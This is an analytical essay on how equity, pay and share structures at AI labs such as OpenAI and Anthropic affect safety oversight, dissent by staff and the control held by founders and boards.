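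Sam Altman's other investments are a more serious concern. He has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, some of which have made deals with OpenAI, and has used start-up shares as collateral for a credit line from JPMorgan. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some of the directors who fired him felt they couldn't judge how he might profit from deals he was making for OpenAI. The board that replaced them adopted stricter rules on conflicts but never published the details.

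Altman's stake in Helion shows how large such a conflict can be. He has been a shareholder since 2014, and much of his wealth is in the company. When Helion was running low on cash, he proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a funding round that would value Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. If the share price rose sixfold, a shareholder whose stake was worth $400 million before the round would gain $2 billion on paper.

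Equity in OpenAI would hardly have changed that calculation. If the shareholder also owned 3.5% of OpenAI, as Brockman does, their share of losing OpenAI's entire $500 million would be $17.5 million. To remove the conflict, they would have to sell the Helion stock or stay out of the decision.

Altman withdrew from formal decisions about Helion, but he had already proposed the investment, and employees had to assess it knowing that their chief executive wanted it. Some were uneasy about this, and staff who reviewed the proposal had doubts. Altman invested in Helion before OpenAI existed and may sincerely believe that OpenAI needs fusion power, but his stake makes it harder for others to trust his judgment. He stepped down from Helion's board in March 2026 because the two companies were considering working together.

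### What the verdict left undecided

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjustly enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted the court to remove both men from their posts, undo the 2025 reorganisation and order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay as much as $150 billion. According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026), the money would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm.

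On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine unanimously found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years. Musk had sued in 2024, and the jurors concluded that any harm to him had happened before the cut-off dates, which International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists as ranging from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim.

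They didn't decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity or whether they had acted for money. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also didn't need to consider Microsoft's part, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, said the jurors had quickly recognised the lawsuit as an after-the-fact contrivance. According to Fortune, Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

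Musk had his own interests, since he owned a competing AI company and had sought control of OpenAI's proposed for-profit business in 2017. His lawyers had strong reason to make Brockman's finances look bad. But Brockman confirmed the holdings under oath, and people can judge how much they influenced him.

### The argument for directors with no stake

If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, a director with no equity would lose no money, so they could consider the danger without worrying about their own savings. If they decided a model was safe to release, outsiders would also have less reason to suspect a financial motive.

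OpenAI's rules strengthen this argument. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A director with $30 billion of stock would have to ignore a possible $6 billion loss, and few people could be sure of doing that.

Fried and Reiter, both of Harvard Law School, call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians". Guardians can override investors for the sake of a mission, and they or their predecessors choose who joins them. Critics usually say guardians will do too little because they depend on people who want profit. The company needs investors' money and the founders' cooperation, and its employees can leave if a decision makes their stock worth much less.

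Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion of stock at the IPO price, so a decision that cut the price by a fifth would cost them about $46 billion. A director with no financial stake may readily vote for such a decision but find it very hard to persuade the staff to carry it out, as OpenAI's directors found when they fired Altman.

Competition weakens guardians further. If one lab's directors stop a profitable project, the lab's engineers may take the idea to another lab or start a new one. Fried and Reiter therefore doubt that guardians at only one or two companies would do the public much good.

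### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Investors can't easily remove them, and nobody can tie their pay to how well they serve the mission because, unlike profit, "benefiting humanity" has no agreed measure. Guardians may therefore harm both investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

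When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that nine of the eleven board seats would belong to directors who chose their own successors. These directors oversaw the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever controlled its finances and operations and appointed its chief executive. For about 20 years, the two sides settled their disagreements privately.

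In July 2021 the board announced that it wouldn't renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because the board objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever opposed the decision. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the group's stock quickly lost almost $10 billion in value. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to run the business there, so the board could no longer stop the sales by letting the licence expire.

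The harm to investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, so the boycott can't explain the whole $10 billion. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive later left, but the Reuters headline they cite links the departure to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

The comparison with OpenAI is also imperfect. Fried and Reiter argue that its directors fired Altman at least partly over safety, yet he returned and several of the people most concerned about safety left, including Sutskever and Murati. They admit that the directors may have had other reasons. Toner testified that the problem was a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. If the directors mainly wanted a chief executive they could trust, they still failed, but it is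 harder to say that they achieved the opposite of their mission. Sutskever and Murati also signed the letter demanding Altman's return and stayed at OpenAI for months afterwards.

Both cases could also support the opposite conclusion, that the guardians had too little power. The ice cream directors failed because Unilever could hand over the Israeli business without their consent, and OpenAI's directors failed because the staff could leave. With more power, the guardians might have got what they wanted, although investors might have lost even more.

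Fried and Reiter's remedy is to let a large majority of stockholders dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic does. They accept that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Fried told Fortune this arrangement had not yet faced a real test. The article also reports that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave guardians this kind of power at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. They had seen such a board in action, which may explain their choice, but they may also have wanted to keep control or raise money more easily.

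Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have tried this arrangement, far too few to estimate how often it fails. Fried also discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. But most of the evidence is public, so readers can check the argument themselves.

### What directors without stock may want

Directors with no equity can still be influenced by their careers, friends and strong opinions. The legal test of disinterest mainly concerns money and relationships, so a director with a passionate belief about an issue would usually pass it.

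Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the Ben & Jerry's board, also ran a nonprofit, the Oakland Institute. She was a trustee of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which helped fund the institute. Fried and Reiter describe her as increasingly focused on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and they argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission. The directors maintained that it was part of their job. A larger financial stake might have made them more cautious about a boycott, but the independent board existed to protect the mission from that kind of caution.

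Toner had professional interests too. As an AI researcher at Georgetown University, she had co-written a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's, and she had reportedly clashed with Altman over it. Her research could make her a better judge of safety, but having published her views could also make it harder for her to change her mind in public. Fried and Reiter write that people's motives are "often hidden, sometimes even from themselves", so Toner might not have known how much these interests influenced her.

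A charity's directors may also want the company in which it holds a stake to make money, even if they own no shares themselves. The OpenAI Foundation's directors decide which causes it supports, so they gain influence when its stake in OpenAI rises in value. A similar motive does no harm to the mission of the trust that controls the chocolate company Hershey, because the trust exists to fund a school and needs the profits, but OpenAI's mission can conflict with profit.

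A director may also feel loyal to whoever offered them the seat. In 2023, Altman and OpenAI's outgoing directors had to agree on the new members, and D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, stayed on. Gioino therefore overstates Altman's role at that time when he writes that Altman selected the current board. Still, new directors who knew what had happened to the old ones had good reason to avoid another fight with Altman.

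### Whether different pay would help

Paying directors in cash would remove the most obvious problem. Suppose one director receives $400,000 a year in cash and another receives the same amount in stock. If a safety delay cuts the share price by a fifth, the director paid in stock loses $80,000 of that year's award, plus a fifth of the value of any stock kept from earlier years, while the director paid in cash loses nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed wages applies well here, since profit is easy to measure and much of a director's safety work isn't.

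The seat would still pay $400,000 a year, which gives the director a reason to please whoever can reappoint them. Whoever controls the payments could also withhold them. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's alleged during their dispute with Unilever that Unilever had refused to pay them. To help its directors resist investors, a company could put several years of fees into a separate fund in advance and appoint each director for a single long term.

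Bonuses for serving the mission would probably make things worse. A board could reward directors for completing safety reviews or reducing reported incidents, but the directors could meet those targets by doing superficial reviews or defining incidents more narrowly. Fried and Reiter's point about open-ended goals applies to any bonus of this kind.

For executives, cash pay does much less to prevent conflicts of interest unless the company also limits their outside investments. Altman's salary was $66,000 in 2024 and he had no direct equity, so his pay gave him almost no reason to raise OpenAI's share price. But he had billions of dollars in other holdings, which gave him a financial interest in which companies OpenAI did business with. Business Today notes that boards of public companies typically restrict such investments by their top executives. OpenAI could do the same and publish its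 rules, so that staff and investors would know when Altman had to stay out of a decision.

Paying directors in cash also does not change the staff's incentives. Ten directors at $400,000 each would cost $4 million, while replacing the stock that OpenAI awarded its employees in 2025 with cash would have cost roughly $6 billion. A lab can easily afford directors with no financial stake in its share price, but they would still need the cooperation of thousands of employees who have one.

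## What it costs to leave or to criticise the company

Employees who think their AI company is making a dangerous mistake can argue internally, criticise the company in public, or resign. Stock can make dissent expensive. Anyone who resigns forfeits their unvested stock. The company may also be able to cancel stock that employees have already earned, or stop them from selling it. If their criticism lowers the share price, they lose money on whatever stock they keep.

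Companies seldom take back vested stock, and in May 2024 OpenAI apologised for threatening to do it.

### Forfeiting unvested stock

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months because he was worried about AI safety. In a post that drew more than 115 million views, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any stock vests, so he left with none, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On an ordinary four-year schedule, another two months would have earned him about an eighth of his award. At OpenAI, which dropped its waiting period in December 2025, he might have kept a little stock.

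Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

Leaving costs much more when the share price has risen since the award. Suppose Anthropic gave an employee $1 million of stock units in early 2025, when a share cost $5.61 after adjusting for the later split. At the IPO price of $83, those units would be worth about $14.8 million. If half hadn't vested, resigning would cost the employee $7.4 million.

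A rival lab might offset some of that loss with a new award, but an employee who wants to criticise the whole industry can hardly expect another lab to compensate them. OpenAI's staff could threaten to quit together in 2023 partly because Microsoft had offered to match their pay. Someone who resigns alone over safety seldom has such an offer.

### How OpenAI could control vested equity

OpenAI's staff used to hold their profit participation units through separate companies. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for one of these, gave OpenAI a great deal of power over people who had left:

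| Term | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| Vesting | OpenAI cancelled all unvested units when someone left. |
| Release of claims | A leaver who didn't sign a release within 60 days lost all their vested units too. |
| Removal | OpenAI could remove a holder whose membership it judged "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel all their units. |
| Buy-back | OpenAI could buy a former employee's units at any time for their "Fair Market Value". |
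| Transfers | Nobody could sell or give away units without consent. |
| Tender offers | OpenAI chose who could sell, how many units, when and at what price. |

Even at a fair price, a buy-back could cost a former employee later gains, because OpenAI could choose the date. Ignoring dilution, units worth $1 million at the $86 billion valuation of early 2024 would have been worth nearly $10 million at the $852 billion valuation of 2026. A former employee bought out in 2024 would have received only the $1 million.

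The removal term was harsher. It required OpenAI to act in good faith, but a company can sincerely believe that a well-informed public critic is harming its interests.

### What departing staff had to sign

A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. An employee who read the 2023 agreement when joining would probably have expected to sign such a promise when leaving. The agreement specified only that the release had to be in a form acceptable to the company.

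The papers that OpenAI handed to leavers went much further. The resignation letter and general release from OpenAI (2024) asked the employee to:

- give up all claims against the company, including claims about whistleblowing;
- refrain from "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements intended to harm its reputation, with no exception for true ones;
- avoid interfering with its relationships with staff, suppliers and investors;
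- keep the terms of the agreement secret forever, except from close family and professional advisers.

In return, the employee kept their vested units. If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could recover those units and its legal costs. The resignation letter gave them 60 days to sign a release, but the release became void if they didn't sign it within seven days. They therefore had only a week to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk most of their savings.

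The release did let former staff give information to government agencies and take part in their investigations. It also preserved rights that the law doesn't allow people to sign away. So a former employee could still report a crime, but could not safely tell a journalist that OpenAI was neglecting safety.

The secrecy term made the ban on criticism more effective. Former employees who had signed couldn't easily explain their silence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were content or afraid of losing their equity.

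A court or arbitrator might not have enforced all this. Contract law generally expects each side to give the other something new, and the employee was only getting back what they had earned. But the dispute would have gone to private arbitration, where the loser had to pay the winner's legal fees, and few people would want to risk millions of dollars to challenge the agreement.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

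Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, didn't sign a non-disparagement agreement. He wrote in a forum thread that he had wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, and estimated that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The thread was started by simeon_c, who wanted donors to reward Kokotajlo for not signing.

He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Refusing the exit papers spared him new obligations but gave him no right to publish OpenAI's secrets. He also admitted he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it.

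Most other leavers had signed, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, which summarises the leaked documents that Vox published that May. It would be unfair to put this down to greed, because many of them may have had no particular criticism of OpenAI to make and so lost little by giving up the right to criticise it.

### The apology and what OpenAI changed

Altman apologised on 18 May 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that the threat "should never have been something we had in any documents". He also said he hadn't known about it. But he had signed the 2023 agreement, and so approved the power to cancel vested units. His signature doesn't prove that he knew how the company was using that clause, since chief executives do sign long contracts without reading every clause. Gizmodo reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating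 officer, signed the restrictive release.

Five days later OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also dropped the ban on criticism from its exit papers and released most former staff from it. The exceptions were those whom OpenAI had also promised not to criticise. If OpenAI keeps its word, Kokotajlo will not lose the units he was ready to give up.

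The threat of losing equity could have pressured employees to sign even if, as OpenAI says in its defence, it never cancelled anyone's equity, because the company would not have needed to carry out the threat if nearly everyone signed.

#### Who gets to sell

OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, but it still controlled tender offers. Earlier offers had made it harder for former staff to sell and had penalised those who joined competitors. In June 2024 OpenAI said that current and former employees could take part equally. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reports that OpenAI nevertheless gave current staff priority in that December's sale to SoftBank. Eligible current employees could each sell up to $10 million of stock. Former employees had the same limit, but OpenAI guaranteed them only $2 million.

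SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock, while holders had $2 billion eligible for sale. If every holder had tried to sell all their eligible stock, former staff would have been left with the entire $400 million that SoftBank didn't buy. The rule applied to former staff whether or not they had criticised OpenAI, so it wasn't a punishment for speaking. But they had seen OpenAI change the rules twice in a year, and some may have thought it wise to stay on good terms with the company until they had sold.

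In a notice, OpenAI (2025) confirms that holders still need its written consent to transfer any of its equity, and that a transfer without consent is void. Former staff therefore can't bypass a tender offer by finding their own buyer.

Staff at the other large labs depend less on their employer's goodwill, because their stock trades publicly. Google DeepMind pays in shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in 2026, so their staff can sell vested shares on the market as the lock-ups end. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. He said it was removing them and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

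### Lowering the value of what one keeps

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of shares that he can't sell until after an IPO and lock-up. The next morning he posted that the frontier labs were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell if they could. He thought OpenAI's valuation could plausibly fall by half, which would cost him $350,000, and said in an interview that he was "just stuck" (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*).

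Ho was arguing against his own financial interest, which makes him more believable. But he also had a new business to promote. He argued that AI models still do badly at work that needs judgment, and his start-up plans to sell the labs data for training models on that kind of work.

An ordinary employee who criticises the company usually loses very little from any resulting fall in the value of their own shares. If Ho's posts had lowered OpenAI's value by 0.1%, he would have lost $700. At Anthropic's IPO price, a 0.1% fall would cost a co-founder about $20 million and all the employees together about $232 million. Critics may have more to fear from their colleagues, who bear nearly all of the loss.

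Some people criticise their company anyway. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger was still working there, and the IPO was about two months away. Such criticism may be easier at Anthropic, whose leaders talk about the dangers of AI, than at a company that denies them.

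### Whether stock options discourage whistleblowing

The best-known evidence that stock keeps employees quiet comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied companies accused of misreporting their finances. They reasoned that false accounts usually inflate the share price, so employees with options gain as long as nobody exposes the fraud. Managers who want to keep it quiet therefore have a reason to grant more options.

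The researchers started from 784 shareholder class actions, according to a lawyer's summary of the study (Posner, 2016). Fortune (2017) reports a final sample of 663 companies that faced such lawsuits between 1996 and 2011. The researchers compared the stock options these companies granted to ordinary staff during the alleged misreporting with those granted by similar companies, and with the same companies' grants in other years. Among the misreporting companies, they then compared those where an employee blew the whistle with those where nobody did.

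The magazine CFO reports these averages:

| Companies | Options given to ordinary staff, as a share of all stock |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies | 2.49% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies with a whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies without one | 2.44% |

Companies that had no whistleblower had given out about 78% more options than those that did. Fortune reports that awards also fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped. That drop fits the idea that managers were using options to keep people quiet, but a company whose fraud has just come to light may also have a lower share price, new managers and less reason to hire, any of which could explain it.

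The comparison between companies has a similar weakness. A fast-growing firm that is short of cash may pay in options and also be tempted to exaggerate its profits. Or employees at the more generous companies may have been happier, and so less inclined to report their bosses. In a discussion of the paper in the same journal, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the researchers, also stressed workplace culture. He blamed the silence of Wells Fargo's staff during the bank's scandal on fear for their jobs, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016).

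Stock could also encourage employees to report fraud. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that long-term shareholders benefit when somebody stops a fraud before it grows. An employee who can't sell for years might therefore want to expose it early, while one about to sell would rather wait.

It's unclear how much of this applies to AI safety. Someone who exposes false accounts can single-handedly bring down the share price, and with it the value of their own options. A researcher who warns that a model may be dangerous is often describing something legal and hard to prove, and investors may ignore it, so stock should discourage safety warnings less than it discourages reports of fraud. But staff at AI labs have far more stock than the employees in the study did. The study gives some reason to worry about the labs, but it doesn't show how many safety warnings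 their staff have withheld.

### What whistleblower laws cover

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report breaches of US securities law to the regulator, which can pay them 10% to 30% of large penalties. An AI lab employee could use it if their company misled investors about a safety problem, but not if the company was reckless and told investors the truth.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, closes part of that gap. It bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. The largest developers must let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company.

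The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may fall outside it. It applies to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people with responsibility inside the company, but not to posts on social media or interviews with journalists. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

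SB 53 doesn't mention equity. An employee fired for making a protected report could argue that they should recover the stock they would have earned. Someone who resigns in protest, as Coxon did, has a much weaker case, because the company took nothing beyond what the contract allowed.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. The bill would let workers who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. How much they recovered would depend largely on whether courts counted stock as pay. If courts didn't, someone with a $300,000 salary who spent a year out of work would get $600,000 in back pay, which might be far less than the value of the unvested stock they had lost.

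### Why companies want these terms

AI labs have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A departing researcher may know how to train a valuable model, or how to get a model to help with a weapon, and publishing either wouldn't benefit the public. Vesting stops people from collecting a large award and leaving the next week. Limits on transfers can also serve an ordinary legal purpose. For example, the 2023 agreement blocked transfers that would have given the company more than 2,000 holders of record, which can trigger public reporting duties.

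Non-disclosure agreements are also common well beyond AI. In a 2018 survey of tens of thousands of workers by the workplace network Blind, over 15% said a non-disclosure agreement had silenced them (IT Brew, 2024). One participant in the thread started by simeon_c had signed OpenAI's at least three times, including once to visit its office. This participant thought such agreements were reasonable because they cover only what a person learns from the company, but considered bans on criticism much worse, especially secret ones. Another replied that in practice people don't want to work out what a vague agreement allows, so they say almost nothing.

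None of these reasons justifies what OpenAI did with vested equity. Departing employees had already signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined, and the exit papers stated that it remained in force, so Kokotajlo could refuse to sign those papers without putting trade secrets at risk. The extra agreement mainly protected OpenAI's reputation, and staff paid for that protection with money they had already earned. OpenAI's valuation rose roughly tenfold in the two years after it dropped the ban on criticism, so the company evidently didn't need the ban to succeed.

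### How vested wealth makes it easier to leave

Suppose four employees of a private AI company each received an award that is worth $4 million at today's price. One joined four months ago and has nothing vested. One is halfway through a four-year schedule. The other two have finished theirs, and one of them has sold $3 million of stock in a tender offer. Ignoring tax, this is where they would stand if they resigned and criticised the company:

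| Employee | Cash from sales | Unvested stock forfeited | Vested stock kept | Loss if the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months' service | $0 | $4 million | $0 | $0 |
| Two years' service | $0 | $2 million | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Four years, sold nothing | $0 | $0 | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Four years, sold most | $3 million | $0 | $1 million | $100,000 |

The newest employees forfeit the most stock on paper if they leave, but they haven't yet done the work to earn it and may not be used to the idea of being rich. Employees who have sold most of their stock can leave most easily.

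The employee who has sold nothing owns $4 million of stock but may be the least free to criticise. If the company can cancel vested stock, as OpenAI could under its old terms, the employee could lose all $4 million. If it can only refuse permission to sell, the employee keeps the stock but can't turn it into cash. Long-serving staff usually receive further awards, so they can seldom leave without a financial loss.

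A stock market listing removes most of this difference once the lock-up ends, because employees can then sell all their shares and resign. Until then, Anthropic staff who want cash before they speak out will have only the tenth of their shares that they can already sell and the money from any shares they sold before the listing.

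## Separating votes from money at Anthropic

Anthropic's listing gave its staff a market for their shares but also brought in outside shareholders who might want the company to move faster or spend less on safety. To limit their influence, Anthropic divided its common stock into five classes that separate voting rights from claims on the company's money. It told investors that the structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarises a CNBC report.

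### The five share classes

The table combines accounts of the prospectus from Financial Express, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* and thezvi's blog. "General votes" are votes put to all voting shareholders together, such as those on shareholder proposals or on electing directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's money | Votes | When it ends |
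|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff and founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | No end date |
| N | Business partners and Anthropic's charitable fund | Yes | No general votes, except where the law requires them | Generally becomes Class A when the holder transfers it to an unrelated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No fixed date |
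| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company (one share) | No | 50.1% of general votes | Once most of the co-founders have gone |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only | When Class F ends |

Some of Anthropic's largest owners hold Class N shares, which carry no vote in ordinary shareholder decisions. Amazon's Class N shares make up 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock, according to Financer.com's *Anthropic IPO*, so its financial stake is larger than that of all seven founders combined. If Amazon sells those shares to an unrelated buyer, the buyer generally gets one vote per share.

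### How little stock the founders need

The founders each kept about 240 million shares after the IPO, including some options and stock units. This is how their money compares with their votes, using the holdings and voting percentages in Financial Express:

| The seven founders together | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares after the IPO | 1.67 billion |
| Value at $83 a share | $139 billion |
| Percentage of outstanding shares | 12.5% |
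| Percentage counting options, stock units and other share commitments | 9.2% |
| General votes from the Class F share | 50.1% |
| General votes from their own Class A shares | about 11% |
| Total general votes | about 61% |

The founders own roughly an eighth of the stock but have three fifths of the general votes. Public investors in the IPO paid about $94 billion and got between 7% and 8% of the votes.

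The founders vote their own shares individually and the Class F share jointly. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Four founders can therefore win any general vote that needs a simple majority, even if the other three and every outside investor oppose them.

Other technology companies protect their founders with supervoting shares, which carry several votes each. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic was preparing something similar. Its founders needed this protection more than most. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest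 stakes in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public.

Ordinary supervoting shares would have suited Anthropic badly because its founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Suppose each founder's share carried ten votes and everyone else's Class A shares carried one. There are roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares, so the founders would have about 74% of the votes today. After giving away 80% of their stock to recipients whose shares carry one vote each, they would have about 32%.

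The Class F share carries 50.1% of general votes no matter how few other shares the founders own. After keeping their promise, they would own about 2.5% of the outstanding stock and still hold a majority of those votes. Four of them, with about 1.4% of the stock, could decide a general vote.

A founder may keep the votes on donated shares. Amodei has irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money should go. He can't spend the value of those shares on himself.

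### Why Anthropic created the trust

The founders' majority doesn't extend to most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which dates from 2023, elects and removes those directors.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that corporate law normally pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, and companies often pay them in stock. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the trust Anthropic's main innovation because it lets people who are supposed to care about the mission choose directors.

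Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic says they hold no equity and don't share in the company's profits. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health.

The trust took almost three years to gain its full influence. In April 2026, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it had elected a majority as promised.

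Unlike the trustees, the directors they choose can own Anthropic stock. Narasimhan has 176,050 shares, worth $14.6 million at the IPO price. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Liddell has stock units for 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000, and he and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million more in the IPO. If a safety delay cut the share price by a fifth, Narasimhan would lose about $2.9 million and Liddell at least $156,000.

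Those sums probably matter little to either man, and they are tiny next to a founder's potential loss of $4 billion. But Anthropic could cheaply remove the doubt by paying its safety committee members in cash.

### If the trust's directors tried to dismiss Amodei

Suppose the trust elected four of the board's seven members. Those four decide that Amodei is taking unacceptable risks and want a new chief executive, but all seven founders object.

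The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves. As NDTV Profit explains, their power is over who sits on the board. The board can dismiss him, though, and normally a majority of directors is enough. If the four stay united, they don't need the support of any founder, employee or investor. (thezvi calls one of the seats in the trust's majority "trickier" than the rest, so a real board might be less predictable than this one.)

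The founders' 50.1% doesn't help at this stage, because shareholders don't vote on who becomes chief executive. The founders can keep Amodei on the board if his seat is one that general shareholders elect, but he would not be chief executive.

| Decision | Who makes it | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | A majority of directors |
| Replace one of the trust's directors | The trust | The trustees |
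| Replace another director | Class A and Class F holders | A majority of general votes, which Class F has by itself |
| Decide how Class F votes | Founder LLC | A majority of the founders |
| Overrule the trust | Founders and staff | Founders with the backing of Class E |

The founders would probably appeal to the trustees first. If the trustees replaced just one of their four directors with someone who favoured Amodei, the vote would go from 4–3 against him to 4–3 for him. The founders might settle the matter privately with five trustees before most employees heard about it.

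Changing the rules would be harder. Delaware law generally requires the board to approve a change to a company's certificate of incorporation before shareholders vote on it, and the four directors could refuse.

The trust's directors could also dismiss other founders. Class F lasts only while enough of the founders remain, and Financial Express describes the votes in Founder LLC as belonging to each "continuing" founder. If dismissed founders no longer count, the directors might be able to end Class F, and Class E with it, by dismissing most of the seven. That would be reckless, since the founders lead much of the company's research and many employees might follow them out. But the founders' voting power may depend partly on keeping jobs that the trust's directors can take away.

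The founders have no comparable way to remove Amodei if the trust's directors support him. If four founders turned against him, they could use Class F to replace the directors whom general shareholders elect, but the replacements would still be a minority of the board.

#### The vote that staff didn't have at OpenAI

According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees would take part through Class E shares, which let them vote on limited matters.

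The more Class E votes the founders need, the harder it would be for them to win. In 2023, about 96% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. A chief executive with that much support would probably clear any threshold, but one who had lost the confidence of a third of the staff might not clear a high one.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff opposed a dismissal by threatening to resign. A formal vote would let Anthropic's employees oppose one without making that threat. Employees who supported the dismissal could vote for it, and if the ballot were secret, they would not face pressure to sign a public letter.

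The vote also weakens the trust when it most needs to act alone. If its directors dismissed Amodei over a danger that founders and staff were ignoring, the founders and staff could reverse the decision, and they are among those who stand to lose the most money from a delay.

During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. At the time, the trust's appointees weren't a majority of the board. They are now, so a handful of directors could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive in an afternoon, as OpenAI's did, though the aftermath would be different.

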